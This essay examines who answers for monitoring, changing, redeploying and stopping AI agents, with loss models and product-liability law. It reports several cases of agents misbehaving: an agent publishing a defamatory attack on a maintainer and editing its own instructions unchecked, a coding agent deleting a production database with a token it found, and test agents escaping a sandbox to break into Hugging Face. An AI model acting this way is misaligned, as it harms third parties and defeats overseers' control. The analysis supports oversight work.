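# Who answers for monitoring, changing, redeploying and shutting down AI agents after deployment

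## The parties and the four decisions made after an AI agent goes live

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as email, payments or code. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, submit expense claims and buy goods. Once an agent is in service, the organisation running it continues to decide how closely to watch it, when to change it, what new work to give it and when to stop it. These decisions can cause or prevent harm even when the product the seller supplied stays the same. The law on defective products mainly covers what the seller supplied, so it usually doesn't reach these decisions, and somebody else has to answer for them. Who that should be depends on which parties are involved with the agent and what each of them decided.

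### Agents that wait and agents that start by themselves

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model reads instructions and plans the steps. The Singaporean regulator IMDA lists the other components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): written instructions, a memory, tools, protocols that link the agent to those tools and to other agents, controls such as access limits and human approvals, and a log. An agent's tools and permissions mainly determine what it can do, while its instructions and the degree of human involvement determine how freely it acts.

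An ordinary assistant works on a request when somebody types one, then stops. A proactive agent starts tasks itself, on a schedule, in response to an event or from its own plan. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a researcher with a paper. At nine in the evening, the agent detects that the paper lacks a summary and some supporting experiments, but the researcher is busy and the main experiments are using the processors. It waits until the researcher is asleep, then runs the missing experiments, adds the results to the appendix and drafts a summary for the researcher to review at the next session. Oh and colleagues call adding the results without asking "executing" and offering the summary for review "suggesting". An agent with permission only to prepare would have gathered the material without showing the researcher anything.

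Some researchers would not call a scheduled agent proactive. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) excludes timers set by the user, because the rule already fixes the trigger. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, put scheduled agents at the second of three levels (reactive, scheduled, situation-aware) and found that none of the five deployed coding agents they compared ranked higher. This narrower definition suits designers who want software that can judge when an interruption is worthwhile. The wider definition, which counts scheduled agents as proactive, is more useful for questions of responsibility, because an order sent by a timer at three in the morning reaches the supplier while nobody is watching, just as an order from the agent's own plan does. However, the person who set the timer knew when the agent would run, which can matter if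 a court later asks what they should have foreseen.

### From the model developer to the person harmed

A model developer trains the underlying model, and a vendor builds or sells the agent. A deployer puts the agent into service and runs it, and users work with it. IMDA divides the vendor's role into platform providers, system providers and tool suppliers, and its list of parties ends with the end user. Affected third parties also belong on the list here, and they may have no dealings with any of the others until something goes wrong.

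One company can hold several of these roles. A firm that builds and runs an agent is both vendor and deployer, and under Recital 83 of the EU AI Act, a company in two roles has to meet the duties of both. EU law uses "operator" for nearly everyone in the supply chain, from manufacturer to importer, while others use it for the agent's user or even for a type of agent. "Deployer" is a less ambiguous word for whoever runs the agent.

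The boundary between vendor and deployer is blurred. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty widely used agents and finds that nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Many business products are kits from which the customer assembles an agent, choosing its triggers, actions and safeguards. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of platform and customer. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026), a paper from four UK regulators, calls the consequence the "many hands problem", meaning that accountability is split among the companies that supplied the parts.

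A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen equipment buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on another company's language model. Day and night, without being prompted, the agent watches stock levels, orders goods when they run low and emails suppliers about prices and delivery dates. The wholesaler has given it a login to the stock system, an account for placing orders, a mailbox and a list of approved suppliers. It can place orders of up to €5,000 on its own, but larger ones need the purchasing manager's approval. The agent keeps a log that the manager can read, and an administrator can switch the agent off from a control panel. The vendor hosts the software and can update it remotely. The suppliers the agent emails and the customers waiting for the goods have no contract with the vendor.

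### Levels of autonomy

The most useful published scale grades agents by what is left for the human to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels:

| Level | Role of the user | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides everything; the agent helps on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
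| 3 | Consultant | Gives guidance and can pause the agent, which plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

An assistant that waits for each request and then hands control back is at level 1 or 2. The wholesaler's agent works at level 4 for large orders and close to level 5 for small ones. If the wholesaler raised the ceiling from €5,000 to €50,000, most of the agent's work would move up a level even though the vendor's product hadn't changed. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They have developers in mind, but the deployer makes much of that decision when the product is configurable.

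Autonomy is also separate from proactivity. Bui and Evangelopoulos define autonomy as acting without supervision, and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. A research tool that works alone for an hour after a request is autonomous but not proactive. The reverse is true of a level 1 agent that suggests search terms unprompted and waits for the user to accept them. Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent is both highly autonomous and highly proactive, because no human starts the task or checks it. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request. An agent that starts work in response to a drop in stock has no such user, and the nearest human is whoever set the trigger, who usually works for the deployer.

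Sources differ on how common such agents are. In March 2026, DRCF placed most practical deployments on the second and third of its five tiers, which run from "tool" to "autonomous actor", and called the top two largely theoretical. Staufer and colleagues, using Feng's scale, reported that business agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. In six of their thirty products, they describe runs that are triggered by a new email or a database change and involve no human during the task. The difference between the two findings partly reflects what the scales measure. DRCF's tiers largely grade how sophisticated the system is, while Feng's levels grade how present the human is, and a fairly simple agent can run entirely unattended.

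Some writers want liability to depend on an agent's level of autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief modelled on British law for self-driving vehicles, would leave liability mostly with the user at the lower levels and shift it towards developers at levels 4 and 5. But the party using the agent often chooses the level, and Interface warns that people might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability.

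### The four operational decisions

An operational decision is a deployer's choice, made after an agent goes live, to do one of four things or not to do it.

- Monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of what a running agent does.
- Reconfiguration means changing a running agent's instructions, tools, permissions or underlying model.
- Redeployment means giving an agent a new task, setting or group of people to serve, or returning it to service after a stop.
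- Termination means stopping an agent, for a time or for good, and withdrawing its power to act.

Monitoring requires both recording what an agent does and reviewing the record, so a log that nobody reads is not enough. Monitoring also differs from control. Installing a filter that blocks suspicious orders is reconfiguration, because it changes what the agent can do, while reading the list of blocked orders is monitoring.

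Revoking permissions terminates an agent only if it can no longer act. If the wholesaler takes away the mailbox but leaves the ordering account, the agent goes on buying with fewer tools, so the change is a reconfiguration. If the wholesaler takes away both, the program may go on reading stock levels, but it can no longer change anything outside itself, and for a supplier's purposes the wholesaler has terminated it. It is easier to make the opposite mistake of stopping the program but forgetting to cancel its passwords. This only partly terminates the agent, since a scheduled restart or a second copy could carry on with the same powers.

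Restarting an agent after an incident counts as redeployment, even if its task and settings are unchanged, because someone has to judge that it is fit to run again. If the wholesaler lowers the order ceiling before restarting the agent, it has made two decisions, a reconfiguration and a redeployment, and it can get one right and the other wrong. An automatic restart after a routine server reboot involves no new judgement, because the relevant choice was made when someone set the agent to restart by itself.

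Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", documents in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A certificate would lapse if the agent's technical specification changed (its model, prompts or tools), which is reconfiguration, or if its operating environment changed, which is redeployment. A deployer can redeploy an agent without noticing. If the wholesaler starts supplying hospital kitchens, its agent has been redeployed even though nobody changed a setting, because it now buys for people who depend on the deliveries in a way that restaurants do not.

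Sometimes the vendor makes the change, for instance by replacing the underlying model. A deployer that learns of the replacement and keeps the agent running has also made a decision. PwC Singapore assigns the team that built its report-drafting agents, rather than the staff who use them, to watch for model changes, according to a case study IMDA published.

Leaving an agent alone is also a decision, and it can create liability even if nobody thought about the agent. Liability covers omissions as well as actions, as Interface explains. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by an expert group called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out the English position. According to the law firm Enyo Law's summary, *Liability in the age of AI*, a deployer is liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and foreseeability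 depends partly on the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised. Few AI cases have reached the courts, as Burges Salmon notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, so this is a careful reading of general principles, much of which judges have yet to test.

A party can be faulted for failing to act only if it had the power to act, and that power depends partly on what the vendor built. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents they studied. Four autonomous agents had no documented stop option, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve agents offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes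 harm, and monitoring and stopping an agent mostly reduce the chance of harm after a failure.

### Causing harm, taking the blame, explaining and paying

"Responsible" can mean at least four things. DRCF mentions an agent that manages an inbox and shares confidential emails inappropriately. Suppose this happens at an estate agency, where a clerk had connected the agent to the mailbox on a manager's orders. The agent's action caused the leak directly, and the clerk's caused it indirectly, so both are causally responsible. For moral responsibility, philosophers usually also require that a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. The clerk may meet neither condition. If no one else meets both, the result is called a responsibility gap.

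Being accountable means having to explain what happened. The estate agency may have to tell the data protection regulator what went wrong even if nobody at the agency deserves blame, and it will need logs to do so. Being liable means having to pay or otherwise put things right. According to *AI and liability* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that an AI system has no legal personality, so any liability has to fall on a person or a company.

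Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. Interface's example is a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in.

Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness. The owner of a dog that bites can have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm that another caused while acting on its behalf. If an electrician's faulty wiring starts a fire, the homeowner can claim against the electrician's employer.

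Vicarious liability fits AI agents awkwardly because courts developed it for human workers. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think it may suit increasingly autonomous agents under US law. They also describe two claims based on the deployer's own carelessness. Negligent hiring means choosing an agent without checking how it works, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it reasonably afterwards. A deployer that chose its agent carefully could still face a claim for negligent supervision.

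## How monitoring and shutdown change the risk of agents that act unprompted

A claim for negligent supervision makes sense only if better supervision would have reduced the harm. With a proactive agent, it often would. When an ordinary assistant goes wrong, the person who asked sees the bad answer. But the wholesaler's purchasing agent works through the night, so if it starts ordering the wrong goods at eight in the evening, it continues until somebody reads the log or a supplier telephones. A firm that notices within minutes loses much less from the same fault than one that notices the next morning.

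### Separating a failure from the harm it does

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a February 2026 paper by Vishal Srivastava and Tanmay Sah, puts this idea into a formula. The expected loss from each decision an AI system makes is

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure turns into harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. The formula holds only if harm never occurs without a failure and the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails.

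Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and a harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With minimal human review, 85% of the failures go through, causing 25.5 harmful incidents and $1,275,000 of losses a month. When people review every approval above $10,000, only 15% go through, and the totals fall to 4.5 incidents and $225,000, even though the AI fails just as often. If the reviewing costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off. The inputs are invented, though, and the large saving follows from the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures.

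The middle term, the chance that a failure becomes harm, is the useful one for a deployer. If a faulty output always does harm once the system acts on it, this is the chance that the system acts on the faulty output. A deployer can measure that chance and design the system to reduce it. It depends on how fast the deployer detects failures, whether staff can override the system and how long the off-switch takes to work.

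The automation score itself is less useful because it may not change when monitoring improves. Srivastava and Sah use the highest of three scores, which measure who makes the decision, how hard it is to override the system and how slowly people detect failures. The wholesaler's agent decides on small orders by itself, so it gets the maximum score of 1 for decision-making. Its overall score would therefore stay at 1 even if the wholesaler cut its detection time from a day to a minute.

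The paper's real-world case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, Knight installed new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system traded by itself for 45 minutes before staff halted it, and the firm lost $440 million, nearly all its capital. Srivastava and Sah set the maximum possible loss at $500 million and the chance that a failure causes harm at 0.9, then work backwards from the actual loss to a failure probability of about 0.98. A single loss can't establish a probability, so 0.98 is only the value that makes the formula produce $440 million.

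Srivastava and Sah then consider what Knight could have done differently. If tighter oversight, including a switch that halts trading within five minutes, had let only 15% of failures do harm, the expected loss would have been about $74 million, or 83% less. If better testing had instead cut the chance of failure to 0.1, the expected loss would have been $45 million, or 90% less. Testing therefore reduces the expected loss more in their own example, although they conclude that Knight should have shifted money from model accuracy to deployment controls. They could still be right if the testing would have cost much more than the oversight, but they don't say what the testing would have cost.

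The assumption that failures are independent of automation is the one most likely to be wrong. Srivastava and Sah concede that heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing at Knight, and that automated systems may handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists a further reason that applies to agents, "repeated exposure", which means that a longer run has more opportunities to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is nearly 10% over ten unchecked steps and 63% over a hundred. A deployer that removes the checks between steps therefore raises the chance that the whole task fails, even though the vendor's system is no more likely to fail at each step.

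Srivastava and Sah suggest that liability could follow the formula, with the developer mainly responsible for the failure rate and the deployer for the chance that a failure does harm. Each party would then pay for what it controls. But these responsibilities are separate only if the deployer's choices don't affect the failure rate. Knight's choices did affect it, because the error arose when the firm installed the software, and Knight was also responsible for the testing that might have caught it.

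Nobody has yet checked the formula against a large set of real incidents. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a credible test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from lightly automated systems, and a count of deployments without incidents. Failure rates alone may be a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

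The formula also has no term for time. It treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, whereas Knight's losses grew by nearly $10 million a minute. If the losses grew at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would still have left a loss of about $49 million. Srivastava and Sah do note that an agent's failures may compound before anyone detects them, which would increase the severity as well as the chance of harm. A risk model for agents that work unattended needs to include the delay before a halt explicitly.

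### What each hour of delay costs

The time from the start of an agent's harmful behaviour until someone stops it is the exposure window. A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, is

expected monthly loss = f × a × q × s × (D + R) × (1 − u)

- f is the number of faults a month.
- a is the number of actions the agent takes in an hour.
- q is the share of those actions that do harm once the agent is faulty.
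- s is the loss from each harmful action.
- D is the number of hours before someone detects the fault.
- R is the number of hours it then takes to stop the agent.
- u is the share of the loss that someone can undo afterwards.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent develops a fault once every two months (f = 0.5) and takes 40 actions an hour. Once it is faulty, one action in ten is harmful, typically an order for goods nobody needs, and each harmful action costs $50. The wholesaler recovers a fifth of the money by returning goods (u = 0.2). Every hour of exposure then adds 0.5 × 40 × 0.1 × $50 × 0.8 = $80 to the expected monthly loss.

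The purchasing manager reads the log each morning, so a fault that starts in the evening runs for about 12 hours before anyone sees it. Finding the administrator who can switch the agent off takes another hour, which makes the exposure window 13 hours and the expected loss $1,040 a month. If the wholesaler installs an alarm that goes off within 15 minutes and lets the person on call stop the agent within another 15, the expected loss falls to $40 a month, a 26-fold reduction with no change to the vendor's product.

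| Change | Who makes it | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (D = 12, R = 1) | – | $1,040 |
| Half as many faults | Vendor | $520 |
| Limit of 10 actions an hour | Deployer | $260 |
| Faster stop only (R = 0.25) | Deployer | $980 |
| Faster detection only (D = 0.25) | Deployer | $100 |
| Faster detection and faster stop | Deployer | $40 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from detecting the fault sooner. A better off-switch saves only $60 a month if the fault goes unnoticed all night, but once detection takes 15 minutes, it cuts the remaining loss by more than half. To bring the monthly loss down to $40 by improving the product alone, the vendor would have to reduce faults from one every two months to one every 52 months.

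The faster response saves the wholesaler $1,000 a month, which might pay for an automatic alarm but not for someone to watch the screen overnight. If each harmful order cost $5,000, the two totals would be $104,000 and $4,000, and a night shift would look cheap. The ratio is 26 in both cases, so a deployer can't use the ratio alone to decide how much monitoring to buy. False alarms also cost money, because the agent stands idle while somebody investigates, and the model doesn't include that cost.

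A fault that runs through a weekend can also be much worse than the average. If it starts at six on a Friday evening and the manager returns at eight on Monday morning, the agent runs for 62 hours before anyone detects the problem and 63 before it stops. That fault costs $10,080, about five times as much as one that starts on a weekday evening.

Many deployers already limit how long agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Proactive agents that run for days don't fit that pattern, and an intrusion in July 2026 gave an idea of how many actions they can take. Agents that OpenAI was testing, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Accountability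 Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no human had directed each step. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later.

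Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The share among all faults may be lower, since a fault that someone catches early may never reach an incident database. Where a stop had been possible and nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop, while for informational and economic harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority.

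### Where the simple model goes wrong

Several terms that are separate in the model change together. If faults arise from individual actions, an agent that works twice as fast develops twice as many faults and does twice as much damage in each hour of a fault, so the expected loss quadruples. A faster agent also produces a longer log, so its faults may take longer to detect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names the volume of agents' activity as one of two main strains on human oversight, because it leads to fatigue and undue trust in the machine.

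Harm may also speed up over time. An agent that records a wrong stock figure can reuse it in later calculations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "contamination", and "cascade" when one error influences several later events. If the harmful share of the agent's actions rose in proportion to the time since the fault began, the loss would grow with the square of the exposure window. The wholesaler's slow response would then lead to 676 times the loss of its fast response, instead of 26 times. Some losses level off instead, for example when the ordering account runs out of money.

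Stopping an agent can take longer than it appears to. Some agents start other agents to do part of the work, and these may keep running after the coordinating agent is shut down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a shutdown pass down the chain, and that every agent expire after a set time in case the signal never arrives. A deployer that records when it ordered the shutdown, but doesn't check which agents were still running, will underestimate R.

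A firm with many agents also risks having them fail at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argues that agents built on the same underlying model share a risk that adding more agents does not dilute. If a model update makes ten agents faulty on the same night, the average monthly loss is the same as if they had failed on ten different nights, but the worst night is far more expensive, and whoever is on call has to find and stop all ten.

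### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

One case from February 2026 has an unusually detailed account of how an operator supervised a proactive agent. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on a program called OpenClaw. Using the account crabby-rathbun, it offered a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, turned it down. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explained that the project required a human behind each contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word article it had published, attacking Shambaugh by name.

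The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh published the statement, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, holds a copy. The operator had told the agent to find faults in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to set up and manage its own scheduled tasks for almost everything, and to write a blog so that the operator could read about its work without having to deal with messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described the arrangement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision", and denied having ordered the article or read it before it was published.

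The operator didn't keep track of the agent's instructions either. A file described the agent's personality in plain English, with lines such as "Don't stand down", and the operator couldn't say when that line had appeared. The agent could reconfigure itself by editing the file, and nobody was checking the changes. The operator also rotated among models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which removed any chance a vendor might have had of noticing the problem.

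According to activity records that Shambaugh posted on The Shamblog, under the same title with "Forensics and More Fallout" added, the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of day-and-night work. The agent told its operator about the hostile reaction, and the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running until six days after the article appeared, and stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports a conditional apology from the operator but no explanation for the six days. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

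In the model's terms, D was probably short because the agent itself reported the trouble, and R was long because the operator chose to leave it running. It's unclear whether the extra days did much more harm. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, although it kept submitting code to other projects. The lasting harm came from the article, which stayed online and persuaded people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. Switching off the agent would not have taken the article down. Requiring the operator to read anything the agent wrote about a named person before it was published could have prevented this harm.

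Some doubt remains about whether the agent acted alone, because the operator is anonymous and no full log of the agent's work is public. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. If the operator did direct it, this was an ordinary smear carried out with a new tool, and it raises no new question about supervising agents.

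### The PocketOS deletion

The exposure-window model fails most badly when a single action does all the damage. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which sells booking and payment software to car rental firms. PocketOS's founder described the deletion in a post that weekend, and the company that hosted the database published its own account.

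Cursor, a programming agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for a token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed deleting live data. The agent sent one command that deleted the database in nine seconds, and the backups stored with it appeared to be gone too.

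A person had assigned the job, so this was not a proactive agent, but nobody had asked it to delete the data. The case is relevant to the model because of its timing. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, faster than in the wholesaler's best case, but too late to prevent the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and its customers were dealing with drivers whose bookings had vanished. Crane spent the day helping those customers rebuild their records from payment histories and emails.

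For an act like this, the expected monthly loss is the chance that the agent commits it in a given month, multiplied by the damage and by the share that nobody can undo. D and R no longer affect the result. If the wholesaler's agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of permanently wiping records worth $500,000, the expected monthly loss would rise by $500. The manager's alarms and quick off-switch, which cut the original $1,040 to $40, would not reduce this added $500.

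Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result, that only prevention can work against irreversible harm, and detection and reversal cannot. They assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is close to assuming the conclusion. If a person has to approve a deletion before it happens, the review does intercept it, and that review counts as prevention. Still, no number of alarms will make up for a missing limit on what the agent may do.

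The agent's written rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rules did not stop it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which many readers took for a confession. A language model can generate such a list without any reliable record of why it acted, so the command and the token's permissions are better evidence than the agent's explanation. Crane concluded that written instructions of this kind are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce the limits.

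The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments and that nothing had warned PocketOS how much this one could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied that narrower tokens did exist, including some tied to a single project, and that this one had access to the customer's entire account. But he admitted that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, somebody had given the agent's environment far more access than the work needed, long before the agent ran.

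Railway's part in the damage is easier to establish. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Railway disclosed this in its documentation. When another customer lost a database on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the warning in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

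Railway also got the data back. It keeps separate copies off-site in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, according to Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirmed the recovery. The off-site copies made the loss largely reversible, though only after a weekend of disruption. Crane hadn't known about them, and the loss had looked permanent to him.

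The 48-hour delay helps more than any alarm could have on its own, because it leaves time to act on the alarm. With the delay in place, Crane's message ten minutes after the deletion would have been early enough to cancel it, and D and R would again have affected the outcome. A deployer can get the same effect by keeping backups that the agent can't access with its passwords, or by holding large payments in a queue until the next day.

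DeBardeleben argues that trust in an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. The wholesaler would then focus most of its effort on a few of the agent's powers. It can return a mistaken order of saucepans to the supplier, so a log and an alarm may be enough for small purchases. But if the agent's ordering account also let it change a supplier's bank details, one wrong change could send the next payment to a stranger. The wholesaler would need to remove that power, or require the manager to approve each use, before leaving the agent to run overnight.

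## Why vendor liability usually stops where the deployer's choices begin

The wholesaler could install an alarm, put someone on call and remove the agent's riskiest powers without any help from the vendor. If it did none of this and the agent caused damage, it might still hope that the vendor would pay. The argument against that hope has four steps:

1. Product liability attaches to a defect that was present when the product left the maker's control.
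2. A later choice to ignore alerts, or to keep an agent running, is not a property of the product.
3. Liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and for these choices that is the deployer.
4. So the vendor does not answer for them.

The claims about defects and later choices describe current law, while the claim about how easily harm can be prevented is a reason to think the law is right. Even if all three are true, they show only that the vendor does not answer for the deployer's choices. The vendor may still have to pay for harm that a faulty agent and an inattentive deployer cause together.

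### The time-of-sale rule

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes a manufacturer strictly liable for damage that its defective product causes. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

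Under Article 7(2)(e), a court deciding whether a product is defective considers when the product came onto the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, when it left that control. Under Article 11(1)(c), the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market, or arose only later.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the manufacturer has to prove when the defect arose. If nobody can establish that, the defence fails. The defence is also unavailable for faults in software that the manufacturer still controls, such as updates, so it is of limited use to a vendor that hosts the agent it sells.

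The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, which left lawyers unsure what counted as a product in the digital age. No court has yet applied the new rules, so any account of how they treat AI agents is based on their wording.

American product liability is mostly state law. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) gives the general rule that a product must have been defective when it came under the buyer's control. Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products, although a vendor that runs the agent itself and charges for the results has a better case for calling the agent a service.

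A leading case on products altered by the buyer concerned a plastic moulding machine in New York. Reed-Prentice sold it in 1965 with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds. The buyer, Plastic Jewel, wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate to let the cord through. In October 1971, the machine severely injured the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks. A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel.

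The state's highest court dismissed the claim. Chief Judge Cooke (1980), in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, held that a manufacturer must make a product that is "safe at the time of sale" but isn't liable when a buyer destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable that may be. Here it was more than foreseeable, because Reed-Prentice's representatives had seen two identical machines with holes in their gates before the sale. The workers' compensation system also barred Robinson from suing his employer. Cooke accepted that this was unfortunate but did not think it justified making the manufacturer pay instead.

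Judge Fuchsberg dissented. He thought it negligent to sell a dangerous machine to a customer who was certain to misuse it, and compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a boy. Plastic Jewel had bought three of these machines before and cut the same hole in each, and it had repeatedly asked for a safer design. An expert witness said that two-handed controls would have cost $200, on a machine priced at $28,000. Fuchsberg's reasoning would also apply to a vendor that knew from its usage data that a customer had muted every alert on three agents, and then sold that customer a fourth. Cooke's rule would probably protect this vendor, as long as the alerts worked when it sold the agent.

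New York courts applied the rule again in 2020, to a mixer-grinder that someone had rewired to bypass its safety interlock. The New York case *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc* states an exception for a product that the manufacturer purposefully built to permit or encourage use without the safety feature. This exception could be a problem for agent vendors, because a customer who turns off an agent's approvals often uses a setting that the vendor provided, whereas Plastic Jewel had to cut through the gate.

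These cases involve machines with moving parts, and how they apply to AI agents is unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say that American law may not cover agents that go rogue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the remaining gaps widest for model developers.

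*Robinson* is also difficult to apply to operational decisions. Plastic Jewel changed the machine, but a deployer that ignores alerts hasn't changed the agent. The vendor therefore can't blame an alteration, and has to show that the agent, as sold, was safe enough for the way people could be expected to use it.

### Foreseeable misuse, missing controls and poor instructions

A vendor designing an agent can anticipate that managers may ignore its alerts, and courts take predictable behaviour into account, even though a manager's decision to ignore an alert is not a property of the agent. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes "reasonably foreseeable use" among the circumstances that bear on whether a product is defective (Article 7(2)(b)). According to its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open the directive, foreseeable use includes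 misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when someone operating machinery loses concentration (recital 31).

A purchasing manager who misses one alert at the end of a long shift seems to fit that description, but one who reads the alert, understands the orders are wrong and leaves the agent running to avoid a delay probably doesn't.

Many real cases will fall between the two because of alert fatigue. Herbosch points out that people are poor at staying attentive during routine work, and that those who often have to override warnings become less alert to the ones that matter. If the wholesaler's agent sends 200 alerts a night, 199 of them false, the manager may ignore the real one. That would be the manager's choice, but the vendor set the alert threshold that made it so likely.

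A later New York case shows how a machine's design can cause its safeguard to fail. Peter Smith, a farmer, bought a tractor-driven post-hole digger in 1996. A plastic shield covered part of its rotating machinery. The shield sometimes hit the ground, broke repeatedly and eventually would not stay on, so Smith removed it and didn't replace it. In October 2004, he lent the digger to a friend. The exposed machinery caught the jacket of the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, and tore off her arm above the elbow.

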